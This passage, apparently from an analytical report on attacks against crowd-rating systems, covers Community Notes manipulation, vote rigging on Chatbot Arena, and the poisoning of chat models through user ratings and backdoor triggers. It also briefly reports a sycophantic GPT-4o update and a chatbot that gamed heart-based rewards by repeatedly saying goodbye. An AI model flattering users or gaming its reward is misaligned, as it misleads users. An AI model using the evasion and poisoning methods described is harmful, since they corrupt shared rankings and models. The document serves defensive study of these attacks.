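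The damage also grows nonlinearly, unlike the shift in a clipped average, which can double when the number of accounts doubles. A few per cent of indiscriminate bad raters did little damage, but slightly more than 10% broke the system. An operator who measured the harm from 5% and extrapolated in a straight line would badly underestimate the harm from 12%.

### Why the filter stops recognising bad raters

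When indiscriminate bad raters were well below 12%, the filter removed almost all of them. Beyond that point, it removed hardly any, because their ratings had shifted the labels it used to judge them.

An attacker can keep a good note from counting against bad raters by pulling its score below 0.40, without getting it labelled "not helpful". The note is then labelled "needs more ratings", and notes with that label don't count towards anyone's record. Suppose a bad rater has rated ten notes early, five good and five poor, and called them all "not helpful". If the labels are right, the rater matches five out of ten and the filter removes them. But if the attack has pushed three of the good notes into "needs more ratings", the rater matches five out of seven, or 71%, and stays. Honest raters who called those three notes helpful get no credit for them.

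The filter also removed honest raters by mistake. In the coordinated attack, they made up most of the raters it removed, even when it caught a good portion of the bad ones.

Truong and colleagues blame the algorithm's vulnerability on the breakdown of the filter, but their supplementary results were largely the same with the filter switched off, which suggests that it matters less than they claim. The bigger problem is probably in the first round of scoring, which has only one scale for representing disagreement. Simulated honest raters differed little in viewpoint in the basic test, so with enough attackers, the main disagreement in the data may have been between attackers and everyone else. The model would then treat good notes as appealing to only one side. This would explain why the collapse is so sudden. It also fits the finding that, in the coordinated attack, the algorithm's estimates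 of how biased notes were became much less accurate above about 15% bad raters.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated bad raters know exactly which notes deserve publication, which real ones would have to guess. Simulated raters also have a single dimension of bias, as the algorithm assumes, though real people are more complicated. Truong and colleagues regard the simulation as a basic test that the algorithm ought to pass. But even with no bad raters, the algorithm left 30–40% of helpful notes unpublished, so part of the problem is noisy scores when most raters see only a small fraction of the notes.

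The simulation understates the algorithm's vulnerability in one respect. It spreads bad raters at random over all the notes, while real contributors choose what to rate. An average simulated note has 92 ratings, so if 12% come from bad raters, that is only about 11. An attacker who cares about one note can have a few accounts rate only that note.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack in *Gaming Consensus*, a joint project between Stanford and X's Community Notes team. One attacker controls k accounts whose rating histories make them look like people with opposing views, and uses them all to support the same note. In a simulation, 100 such accounts spread over most of the viewpoint scale. Among real notes that scored below the median and had at least ten ratings, fewer than ten extra ratings would have pushed up to 10.7% over the publication threshold, though none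 of the notes with the very lowest scores. The researchers estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone numbers. Many published notes could also be taken down with a handful of ratings each.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If everyone who likes a note sits on one side of the scale, and someone further out on the same side dislikes it, the model may estimate that the note leans the other way and predict that raters on that side would like it. So whether a rating raises or lowers a note's score depends on who else has rated the note.

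These figures are for the core model alone. X has other safeguards, and a newly published note attracts more ratings from honest contributors, which can undo the attack.

### Who can become a rater

To rate notes, an account must be at least six months old and have a verified phone number from a trusted carrier. The number must not belong to another Community Notes account (Gadgets To Use, 2024), so an attacker with k accounts needs k numbers. Birdwatch's *Signing up*, an early guide with a similar rule, describes the aim as making it more likely that contributors are real people. An X representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the account must also be in good standing and that X admits applicants each week through a randomised process (openparliament.ca). An attacker therefore has to prepare accounts well in advance or obtain ones that already qualify.

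Real campaigns have not needed a large share of all raters. Indicator, a news site, found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect 84 posts by Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts unhelpful, and an unusually high proportion of the notes lost their "helpful" status. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, which could have been run by five volunteers or by one person with five phones.

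Admission checks don't prevent real supporters from coordinating either. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the operator of the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note had been public but lost that status about a day after it was first proposed. Researchers found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another. It is hard to know how much difference the requests made, since notes also lose public status when ordinary readers see them and disagree.

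### Safeguards and changes since the simulation

X already had some protection against coordination when Truong and colleagues ran their tests on code from June 2025. In May, it had extended its detection of suspiciously similar rating patterns, as BetaNews reported in *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). Flagged ratings no longer help a note reach "helpful" status. Selvam and colleagues think this safeguard is the best suited to countering their attack, because accounts that support one another on note after note become easier to spot. An attacker can avoid detection by using fresh accounts, but then needs a larger k for a long campaign.

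Community Notes also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. The attack in *Gaming Consensus* satisfies the four-rating rule almost automatically, since its accounts already appear to be on both sides.

*Gaming Consensus* is the closest thing to a reply from X. It mentions the simulation by Truong and colleagues as concurrent work and doesn't dispute its results. As part of the project, X introduced a safeguard called population sample filtering. The algorithm recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X itself asked contributors to give, and doesn't show the note if the result differs too much from the ordinary score. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the attacker would need about 1,000 accounts instead of ten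 to get ten ratings into the sample.

Sampling in effect forces the attacker to control a share of all raters. It offers little protection against someone who already does, because a random sample from a population with 12% bad raters will also contain about 12%. The filter can stop a bad note from appearing, but it can't restore a good note that attackers have voted down, which is the harm that Truong and colleagues simulated. The four-rating rule and the check on very active raters have the same limit. Published notes have modest protection because in some cases they have to fall below 0.39, not just 0.40, before X removes them.

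Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of notes published from one side. Because the attack also distorts the algorithm's estimate of which side a note is on, they recommend checking that estimate against an outside source.

In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose a change to the scoring model itself. The standard model adjusts for viewpoint but otherwise gives all raters equal influence on a note's helpfulness score, $i_n$. The new version multiplies $i_n$ by a weight estimated for each rater, whereas the standard model in effect sets every weight to 1. Raters get more weight if their ratings, adjusted for viewpoint, track the estimated quality of notes. The researchers tested this on 45 million real ratings, adding attacks in which 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters targeted notes from the opposing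 side. The average squared shift in the targeted notes' scores was 8% to 39% smaller than under the standard model. The attackers were existing raters with established records, so the test resembles an attack with hijacked accounts.

But the weights still come from a consensus that includes the attackers. In another test, Goyal and colleagues replaced the ratings of randomly chosen people with partisan, random or uniformly positive ones. When there were 1,000 of these bad raters, their average weight was 0.48, compared with 1.00 for honest raters. When there were 100,000, it rose to 0.62. Honest raters' weights rose too, and the method still separated the two groups, but the bad raters weren't working together. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group could shift the quality estimates used to evaluate every rater.

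## Chatbot Arena: how a vote cap turns into a number of accounts

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. It began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley. The same person can vote many times on Arena, whereas a Community Notes account can rate each note only once, so the number of accounts an attacker needs on Arena depends on m, the cap on votes per account. Two 2025 studies estimated how many votes it would take to move a model up the leaderboard, and one of them converted that number into a cost.

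### How Arena ranks models

A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if cast while the models were anonymous.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. If model i has score $Q_i$ and model j has score $Q_j$, the probability that a user prefers i is

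$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(Q_j - Q_i)/400}}$$

The software finds the scores that best fit all the votes. A lead of 100 points means users prefer the higher model about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means about 51%. Neighbouring models on the leaderboard can have scores so close that a small number of extra votes is enough to swap them.

### Who gains from moving a model

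AI companies use Arena rankings as evidence that their models are good. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, give the example of Google's chief scientist, who cited a high ranking when announcing a model. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. Arena itself raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

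People with no connection to an AI company can also profit from Arena, by betting on its rankings. Kalshi and Polymarket, two sites where users bet on future events, both have markets that settle according to Arena's text leaderboard on December 31, 2026, according to DeFi Rate. A similar market on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026 had about $1.85 million in trades, based on figures in Struct's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30*.

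A bettor needs the false ranking to last only until the market settles. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by Castle, a company that sells bot detection, describes a case from June 2026 in which a song briefly topped Spotify's US chart. Kalshi settled a market on that result before Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams, which dropped the song to fourth place. No public evidence links the streams to the bets.

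### 696 votes, but 45,000 interactions

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) simulates an attacker who works out which model wrote each answer and votes for a chosen target whenever it appears. The research team came from Google and four universities and included members of the Arena team, who supplied the simulation platform. Anonymity gave weak protection, because a simple classifier based on the words in an answer could usually tell one model's answers from those of 21 others with more than 95% accuracy if the attacker chose the prompts well.

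The researchers then ran the attack offline, adding its votes to 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users. They assumed that the attacker identifies the target correctly 95% of the time and doesn't vote when the target seems to be absent. They counted votes separately from interactions, which include every prompt the attacker submits, with or without a vote.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes | Interactions |
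|---|---|---|
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Interactions outnumber votes by about 65 to one because the attacker can't choose which models appear. The data covered 129 models. If all of them are equally likely to appear, a given model is in two out of every 129 pairings, so an attacker needs about 45,000 pairings to see it 696 times. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes. The model in 129th place needed 381 votes to climb four places.

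New models can appear much more often than this. On October 13, 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit 100 prompts to the live site, voting "tie" each time to avoid favouring any model. Two versions of Yi-Lightning, which came out two days later, wrote 20% of the answers. If they wrote equal shares, each appeared in about a fifth of the pairings. At that rate, an attacker would meet the target 696 times in about 3,500 interactions. Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets the site show new and leading models more often. The site also reweights the votes to keep the scores unbiased, which may weaken each extra vote for a model that appears often.

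### Using the pairings that don't include the target

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. Because the software fits all the scores together, a vote between two other models can affect the target. If the model just above the target loses to a third model, its score falls and the target may overtake it. If a model that the target has often beaten wins against another model, the target's earlier wins over it count for more. An attacker who can identify every model, not just the target, can therefore use every pairing.

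With this method, Min and colleagues could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. They count every pairing as a vote, so their figure should be compared with the 45,000 interactions, not Huang and colleagues' 696 votes. The comparison is still rough, because their main tests promoted models ranked far below second place.

The second study tested both methods on the same models, which makes them easier to compare. In an idealised test with 20,000 manipulated votes and known model identities, voting only on the target's pairings raised a model by about four places on average, while voting on every pairing raised it by about ten. Voting on every pairing raised the target by five or six places even when the target never appeared in the new pairings. In a test where the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the pairings, this method still raised the target by four to six places.

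### From a number of actions to a cost

Huang and colleagues give a formula for the cost of an attack. For an attack that needs N actions, it multiplies the number of accounts, N/m rounded up, by the account price p, then adds a cost a for each action and a fixed cost F, such as building the classifier:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil p + N a + F$$

The table applies this to the move from second place to first. The last column shows how the same cap affects an honest enthusiast who would otherwise vote on 200 pairings.

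| Cap per account (m) | Accounts if the cap covers all interactions (N = 45,000) | Accounts if it covers only votes (N = 696) | Honest votes lost out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 450 | 7 | 100 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 70 | 190 |

A cap on all prompts is far stronger than a cap on votes alone, because it also counts the tens of thousands of pairings that the attacker skips. But this advantage disappears against Min and colleagues' method, which skips very few. If such an attack needs 500 votes, the attacker needs only five accounts under a cap of 100, whether the cap counts prompts or votes.

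The number of accounts needed also depends on how long the attack lasts. With a cap of 10 votes a day, an attacker who spends 30 days can cast 300 votes from each account, so they need 150 accounts instead of 4,500. Prediction markets announce their settlement dates months ahead, which gives an attacker plenty of time.

Even the tightest cap in the table would mainly affect heavy users, since the average user in the data cast only 3.5 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest setting m from the usual distribution of use, for example at the median, but a cap at the median could restrict almost half of all users. If a few people cast a large share of Arena's votes, as on Digg, a cap would remove much of the leaderboard's data. Each fake vote would then count for more, so N would fall too. An attacker facing a cap ten times tighter may therefore need fewer than ten times as many accounts.

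A cap also adds little to the cost of an attack if accounts are cheap. At an illustrative price of $1 each, the 450 accounts needed under a cap of 100 would cost $450, about the same as the classifier, which Huang and colleagues priced at no more than $440. They recommend requiring people to log in through an existing email, phone or social media account. Honest users usually have one already, while an attacker has to obtain hundreds.

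The operator can instead raise a, the cost of each action, by requiring a CAPTCHA before every vote, or by ignoring or giving less weight to prompts that have been used before. The classifier in the first study needs new training data for each prompt, which costs up to $2.20, so 45,000 different prompts would cost up to $99,000. But Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it had not seen in training, so an attacker may be able to avoid most of this expense. A company promoting its own model can also avoid it by keeping a record of the model's answers or hiding a watermark in them.

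### Spotting suspicious voters

An operator can also look for accounts whose votes differ from those of honest users. Huang and colleagues test this by first estimating, from past votes, how likely an honest user is to make each choice. For an account with choices $x_1, \dots, x_n$, they calculate

$$T = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \Pr(x_i \mid \text{honest})$$

A high T means that an honest user would be unlikely to vote this way. The test simulates many honest users and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as large. By design, it also flags up to about 1% of honest users, which would be nearly 4,800 people in this data.

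The test catches an attacker who votes for the target and chooses at random in other pairings. It fails against one who instead votes in those other pairings for whichever model ranks higher on the public leaderboard. The target is absent from roughly 98% of pairings, and in those the second attacker looks normal.

Tighter caps make this problem worse. With 10 interactions per account, about 86% of the attacker's 4,500 accounts would never meet the target, so they would have no reason to cast a dishonest vote. Most of the others would cast only one, which is too little evidence to distinguish them from honest people with unusual taste. Rate limits therefore make tests of individual accounts somewhat less effective.

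Using every pairing leaves more evidence, but Min and colleagues could hide that too by making about 20% of the attacker's votes look normal. The detection rate then fell to 20%, and the target kept more than 85% of its gain in rank.

### Publishing a slightly wrong ranking

Huang and colleagues' answer to an attacker who copies the leaderboard is to publish a slightly wrong one. The operator keeps the true scores private and adds random noise to the public ones. An attacker who follows the public ranking will then sometimes favour the wrong model, in a way that the operator can predict. For each account, the operator compares two probabilities:

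$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{votes} \mid \text{copying the public ranking})}{\Pr(\text{votes} \mid \text{honest})}$$

A high ratio suggests copying. If the operator knows both probabilities exactly, no other test can catch more attackers at the same false-alarm rate. In the experiments, more noise made attackers easier to catch but moved models further from their true ranks. This is a serious drawback for a leaderboard, since people visit it for an accurate ranking.

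The defence also assumes that the attacker has no better way to estimate honest users' opinions. But an attacker could judge the answers on their merits, or have a language model do so. The paper suggests showing each user perturbed rankings. If every account saw different noise, an attacker with 100 accounts could average the rankings and reduce the noise about tenfold.

Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards any vote against a model that the existing scores strongly favour, regardless of who controls the account. With the threshold at a 70% predicted chance of winning, their attack still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter also discards honest votes for the underdog, which should occur up to 30% of the time in such pairings. Losing those votes makes a wrong score harder to correct.

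### Arena's safeguards since the studies

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues reported it a month later. At the time of the first study, the platform knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. It already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. Zhao and colleagues found that Arena had a reCAPTCHA check and a daily limit on votes from each network address in October 2024, but their program still got its 100 votes through.

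In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The stated aim was to exclude people who vote arbitrarily, but the changelog does not describe the test for anomalous patterns. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently, including one for votes where an answer reveals the model's identity.

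Since May 2026, the leaderboard has also included votes from people who came to chat with a single model. Arena turns 10% of those sessions into anonymous pairings. This adds many honest votes, which should raise N. Unlike the sampling filter on Community Notes, however, the change doesn't stop an attacker from using the ordinary voting page, where Arena's FAQ says people are welcome to vote as often as they like. Arena may still have an undisclosed rate limit, but without a published m, outsiders can't calculate how many accounts an attack would need.

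An anonymous forum user claims to have manipulated the ranking with automated votes and made money on prediction markets. The claim remains unverified, and Arena responded that its protections would defeat such an attack. Castle notes that neither of the 2025 studies shows what manipulating the leaderboard would cost today.

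## Chat models trained on user ratings: why the count of poisoned ratings matters

Unlike votes on Arena, which change a ranking, ratings in a chat app can change the model itself. Most chat apps put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and several developers use the clicks as training data. In one experiment on a small model, 100 dishonest ratings had a large effect even when mixed with 10,000 honest ones. If the same is true of commercial systems, an operator can't rely on honest users' ratings to outweigh an attacker's, and a per-account limit matters much more.

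### How a rating becomes training data

Some training methods use ratings directly to adjust the chat model's weights, so that an upvoted answer becomes more likely and a downvoted one less likely. Other methods first train a reward model to predict how users would rate an answer. The chat model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

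Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how this worked for Meta's chatbot:

1. Users can press on an answer and add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of answers.
2. The team collected a million answers, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get one.
3. The chat model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training reinforced the best. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each with its own prompts, kept the pursuit of hearts in check.

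In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more hearts than the baseline. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, compared with 0.72% for the baseline, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The test involved no attacker, but it shows how a modest pattern in some users' ratings can change what everyone else sees.

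Ratings can also have a less direct role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and used the predictions to help select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators, because signals from live users were noisy even after extensive filtering. A false thumbs-up should do less damage in this system, because training also depends on judgements that the attacker doesn't control.

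### Who trains on ratings, and what they publish about limits

In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ratings and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining this behaviour. OpenAI may train on any conversation a user rates, even if they have opted out of training, according to its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

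Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company may train on rated conversations and stores them for up to five years. *Feedback*, the policy for Google's developer tool AI Studio, says that ratings help Google develop its machine-learning technologies. Cursor also trains its coding model on users' reactions.

Developers publish little about per-account limits. OpenAI's description of the update, Anthropic's page and the paper by Han and colleagues don't mention any. The closest published rule is in *CharacterFlywheel*, which caps each character's share of the selected conversations at 3%. Nie and colleagues adopted the cap to stop popular characters from dominating, and their list of selection rules includes no such cap for users. Developers may well have limits that they keep private, as many operators do with anti-abuse rules.

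Privacy measures can make such a limit harder to enforce. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google's *What happens when you send feedback* says that it disconnects feedback from the account before human reviewers see it. After this step, 100 ratings from one user look the same as one rating from each of 100 users. An operator therefore has to apply the cap beforehand or keep a pseudonym that shows which ratings came from the same account.

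### An attacker who can only prompt and rate

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could teach a model something false. Earlier attacks on preference training mostly relied on the attacker writing both the prompt and the answer. An ordinary user can write only the prompt, and so has to get the model to produce the false answer before upvoting it.

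The attack works best when the model gives the false answer only some of the time, so it uses prompts designed to make a true answer and a false one about equally likely. If the model almost never gives the false answer, the attacker has nothing to upvote, and if it always does, the model learns nothing from the upvote. Of two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 gave the false answer in 47% of attempts and Zephyr in 68%. GPT-5 gave it in 43%, which suggests that this step also works on much stronger models, though the researchers did not retrain GPT-5.

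In a typical experiment, the researchers mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset. They trained the model on this mix with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They then asked the model about the same subjects without the attacker's special prompts, either as a choice between a true and a false answer or as an open question. The main results are for Zephyr, with Qwen as a cross-check.

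| Goal and training method | Poisoned examples | Poisoned choice, multiple choice | Poisoned answer, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in an invented animal (KTO) | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Little change |
| Believe fake financial news (KTO) | 200 of 2,000 | 81% | Little change |
| Believe fake financial news (KTO) | 100 added to 10,000 clean | 73%, up from 34% | – |
| Write insecure code (KTO) | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
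| Believe in an invented animal (DPO) | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

The two figures for the invented animal come from two versions of the attack. The model did worse when the attacker's prompts also included the question the researchers later asked. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so an operator who checks new model versions only against standard benchmarks would probably miss the attack.

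### Where the attack was weak

On the multiple-choice questions, a model that picks between two answers at random will choose the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore shows that the model stopped favoring the true answer, but not that it learned to treat the animal as real. The 65% for the stronger version and the 73% and 81% for fake news are better evidence that it learned the false claim.

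People rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from when they ask it a question. In open-ended answers about the animal and the news, the model kept reverting to what it had said before the attack, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it gave a poisoned answer only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues expect that enough poisoned feedback would overcome this resistance, but they haven't shown it.

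The open-ended tests also used a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, to keep the model from breaking down. That could explain some of the difference. But when the attacker could write training examples directly, 93% of open-ended answers about the invented animal were false. The bigger obstacle is probably that what the model learns from the ordinary attacker's ratings on contrived prompts only partly carries over to normal questions.

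Insecure code was the exception. The attacker wanted the model to write code that turned off a security check when connecting to a website, and the model did so in 60% of open-ended solutions. The model could already write such code, so the ratings only had to make it do so more often. This may be the more realistic threat, since a user could easily overlook one bad setting in a program that otherwise works.

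The effect was also much smaller with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. It was 11%, compared with 51% or 65% with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. The vulnerability does not seem unique to KTO, but its size clearly depends on the training method.

The researchers simulated all of the ratings and did not test a commercial system with its own filters, reward models and later training. They acknowledge that such systems may have safeguards they couldn't examine.

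### Why more honest ratings may not dilute the attack

In the fake-news experiments, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and so doesn't counteract them.

The clipping bound kC/n does shrink as the number of accounts grows, because a federated server averages all n contributions into a single update. Ordinary fine-tuning instead goes through the data in small batches and updates the model after each one, so more data means more updates rather than smaller ones.

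Suppose each batch has b examples, the learning rate is η, and no example's gradient is longer than C. In a single pass through the data, one example moves the model by at most ηC/b. An attacker with k accounts and m ratings per account can then move it directly by at most

$$\frac{\eta\, k\, m\, C}{b}$$

The number of honest ratings doesn't appear in this calculation. This is a simplification, since most modern training software rescales its steps, but it fits the experiment. The multiple-choice tests used batches of 33, so 2,000 examples took about 61 updates and 10,100 took about 306. In both cases, a poisoned example made up 1/33 of its batch.

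By the same calculation, honest users do help when the operator uses their extra data to make batches larger. If an operator has five times as much data and makes batches five times larger at the same learning rate, each poisoned rating has a fifth of the effect. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor needs large batches because live feedback is so noisy. Those batches may also make its model harder to poison.

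Training on a fixed-size sample also restores dilution, so the attacker needs more poisoned ratings as the total grows. Suppose users submit 10 million ratings and the operator trains on a random million. The attacker then has to submit about 1,000 ratings to get 100 of them into the training data. If the total grows to 100 million, the attacker needs about 10,000. Sampling probably protects rare signals less, because an operator will want to keep most of them. At Meta's rate of one heart per 1,000 answers, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million answers.

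Honest ratings also help when they concern the same subject as the poisoned ones. If thousands of users ask about the stock market and downvote a false report of a crash, their ratings oppose the attacker's. Nobody is likely to downvote false claims about an obscure subject or an invented animal. Honest users also don't always prefer the better answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of ratings given to Anthropic's Claude, found that users tended to approve of conversations with the potential to disempower them, at least in the short term.

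### The evidence from pretraining

Stronger evidence that the count matters comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

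At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker would have had to plant far more documents as the models grew.

The researchers found much the same in fine-tuning, which is closer to training on ratings. They taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the trigger made the model answer in German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

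The number of poisoned examples needed rises slightly with the amount of clean data. By the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the Llama results, 100 times as much clean data raises it by only three or four examples. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide to what would happen with 100 million examples.

These results may not apply to user ratings. The attacker in these experiments wrote the poisoned text, including the response the model was meant to learn, while a user who can only rate is limited to responses the model generates. The gap between 93% and almost no change in open-ended answers shows how much this limit can matter.

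A trigger also makes the attacker's task easier. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so clean examples don't teach the model to ignore it. False claims about real companies or laws are harder to teach the model, because other training data will often contradict them.

A reward model adds another step, because poisoned ratings have to change its scores before those scores can change the chat model. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and was probably useful only for tone. Poisoned ratings might therefore fail to teach the chat model false facts but still make it more flattering. Neither *LLM Hypnosis* nor the study by Souly and colleagues tested an attack through a reward model.

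Later training can also remove what the attacker taught. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, 50 to 100 examples that taught the model to answer German questions in English greatly weakened the attack. But those examples targeted the unwanted behaviour, so the operator would have to know which behaviour to correct. Training on unrelated clean data also worked in the Llama tests, but took about 100,000 examples. If a system learns from ratings continuously, honest users can undo an attack over time, but the attacker can also repeat it.

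### From 100 ratings to a number of accounts

If an attack needs a fixed number of ratings, the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up, as in the Arena calculation. The table assumes that all the attacker's ratings enter the training data and that the cap covers the whole period in which the operator collects ratings.

| Attack | Ratings needed (N) | Accounts at a cap of 50 | Accounts at a cap of 5 | Accounts at a cap of 1 |
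|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news, multiple choice | 100 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Insecure code, open-ended | 200 | 4 | 40 | 200 |
| False claims, open-ended (16% success) | 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Hillel and colleagues describe their attacker as a single user, so they assume that one account may submit hundreds of ratings. Even a fairly loose cap on ratings per account would prevent this. But 20 accounts, or even 100, is not many for a determined attacker, and AI companies have found much larger clusters of fraudulent accounts.

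As on Arena, an attacker can get around a daily cap by spreading the attack over weeks. The operator therefore has to count an account's ratings across the whole training set, including any reused from earlier years.

The cap should also be a fixed number of ratings, not a percentage. If each user were limited to 3% of the data, as with Meta's characters, one account could contribute 300 ratings to a set of 10,000 and 30,000 to a set of a million. Bursztein's advice that no small group should supply a large fraction of the training data has the same weakness. It makes sense when the damage depends on the attacker's share of the data, but it allows too many examples when a few hundred are enough to do harm.

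A tight cap would probably do less harm here than on Arena. At Meta's rate, a typical user reads about 5,000 answers for every five hearts they leave, so a cap of five would rarely affect them. It would mostly remove ratings from people who react far more often than most, although they might supply a large share of the data.

Operators can also increase the number of ratings an attack needs. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. A lower learning rate would also make the model learn more slowly from honest users. Operators could instead discard a rating if the user's prompt already contained most of the answer, as it did in the attacks that spread false claims. This would discard ratings from people who paste in text for proofreading. It would probably also miss the insecure-code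 attack, in which the prompt named only one setting and the model wrote the rest.

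## Training on users' phones: clipping, differential privacy and groups of devices

Chatbot developers publish little about per-account limits, but Google has described in detail the limits it uses to train Gboard, its Android keyboard, on what people type. Each phone can change the model only slightly in any round, and Google limits how often each phone can take part. Google also adds random noise to hide what any one phone contributed. The noise comes with a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy, which also limits poisoning. But the guarantee covers a single device, and it weakens very quickly against someone who controls several.

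### A round of training

Gboard's language models suggest the next word and correct typing errors. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google trained more than twenty of them. A round works like this:

1. The server selects phones that are charging and on an unmetered network, and needs at least 6,500 of them to report back.
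2. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it on text typed on that phone, and computes how far the parameters moved.
3. The phone clips this update to a length of at most C, which Google set to 5.
4. The server adds the updates together, adds Gaussian noise and divides by the number of phones. The noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of zC, where the noise multiplier z is 7.
5. A timer on the phone stops it from taking part again for two to six days, depending on the model.

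*Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) reports the same clipping bound and number of phones for 3,000 rounds of live training on English keyboards.

With these settings, one phone can move the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008, per round. About seven phones would have to push in exactly the same direction in the same round to match the typical noise in that direction. But the noise partly cancels out over successive rounds, so it hides a sustained push less well, which is why it matters how often each phone takes part.

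*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system that Google has since put into production. Phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates, and Google's servers do the training inside trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that the operator can't look into and that can prove which program they are running. Because all the data arrives before training starts, the program can space out each phone's contributions as far as possible. The table compares the two systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds.

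| Setting | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Devices per round | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Noise multiplier (z) | 7.38 | 5.16 |
| Most rounds any one device joined | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between a device's contributions | 561 | 1,822 |

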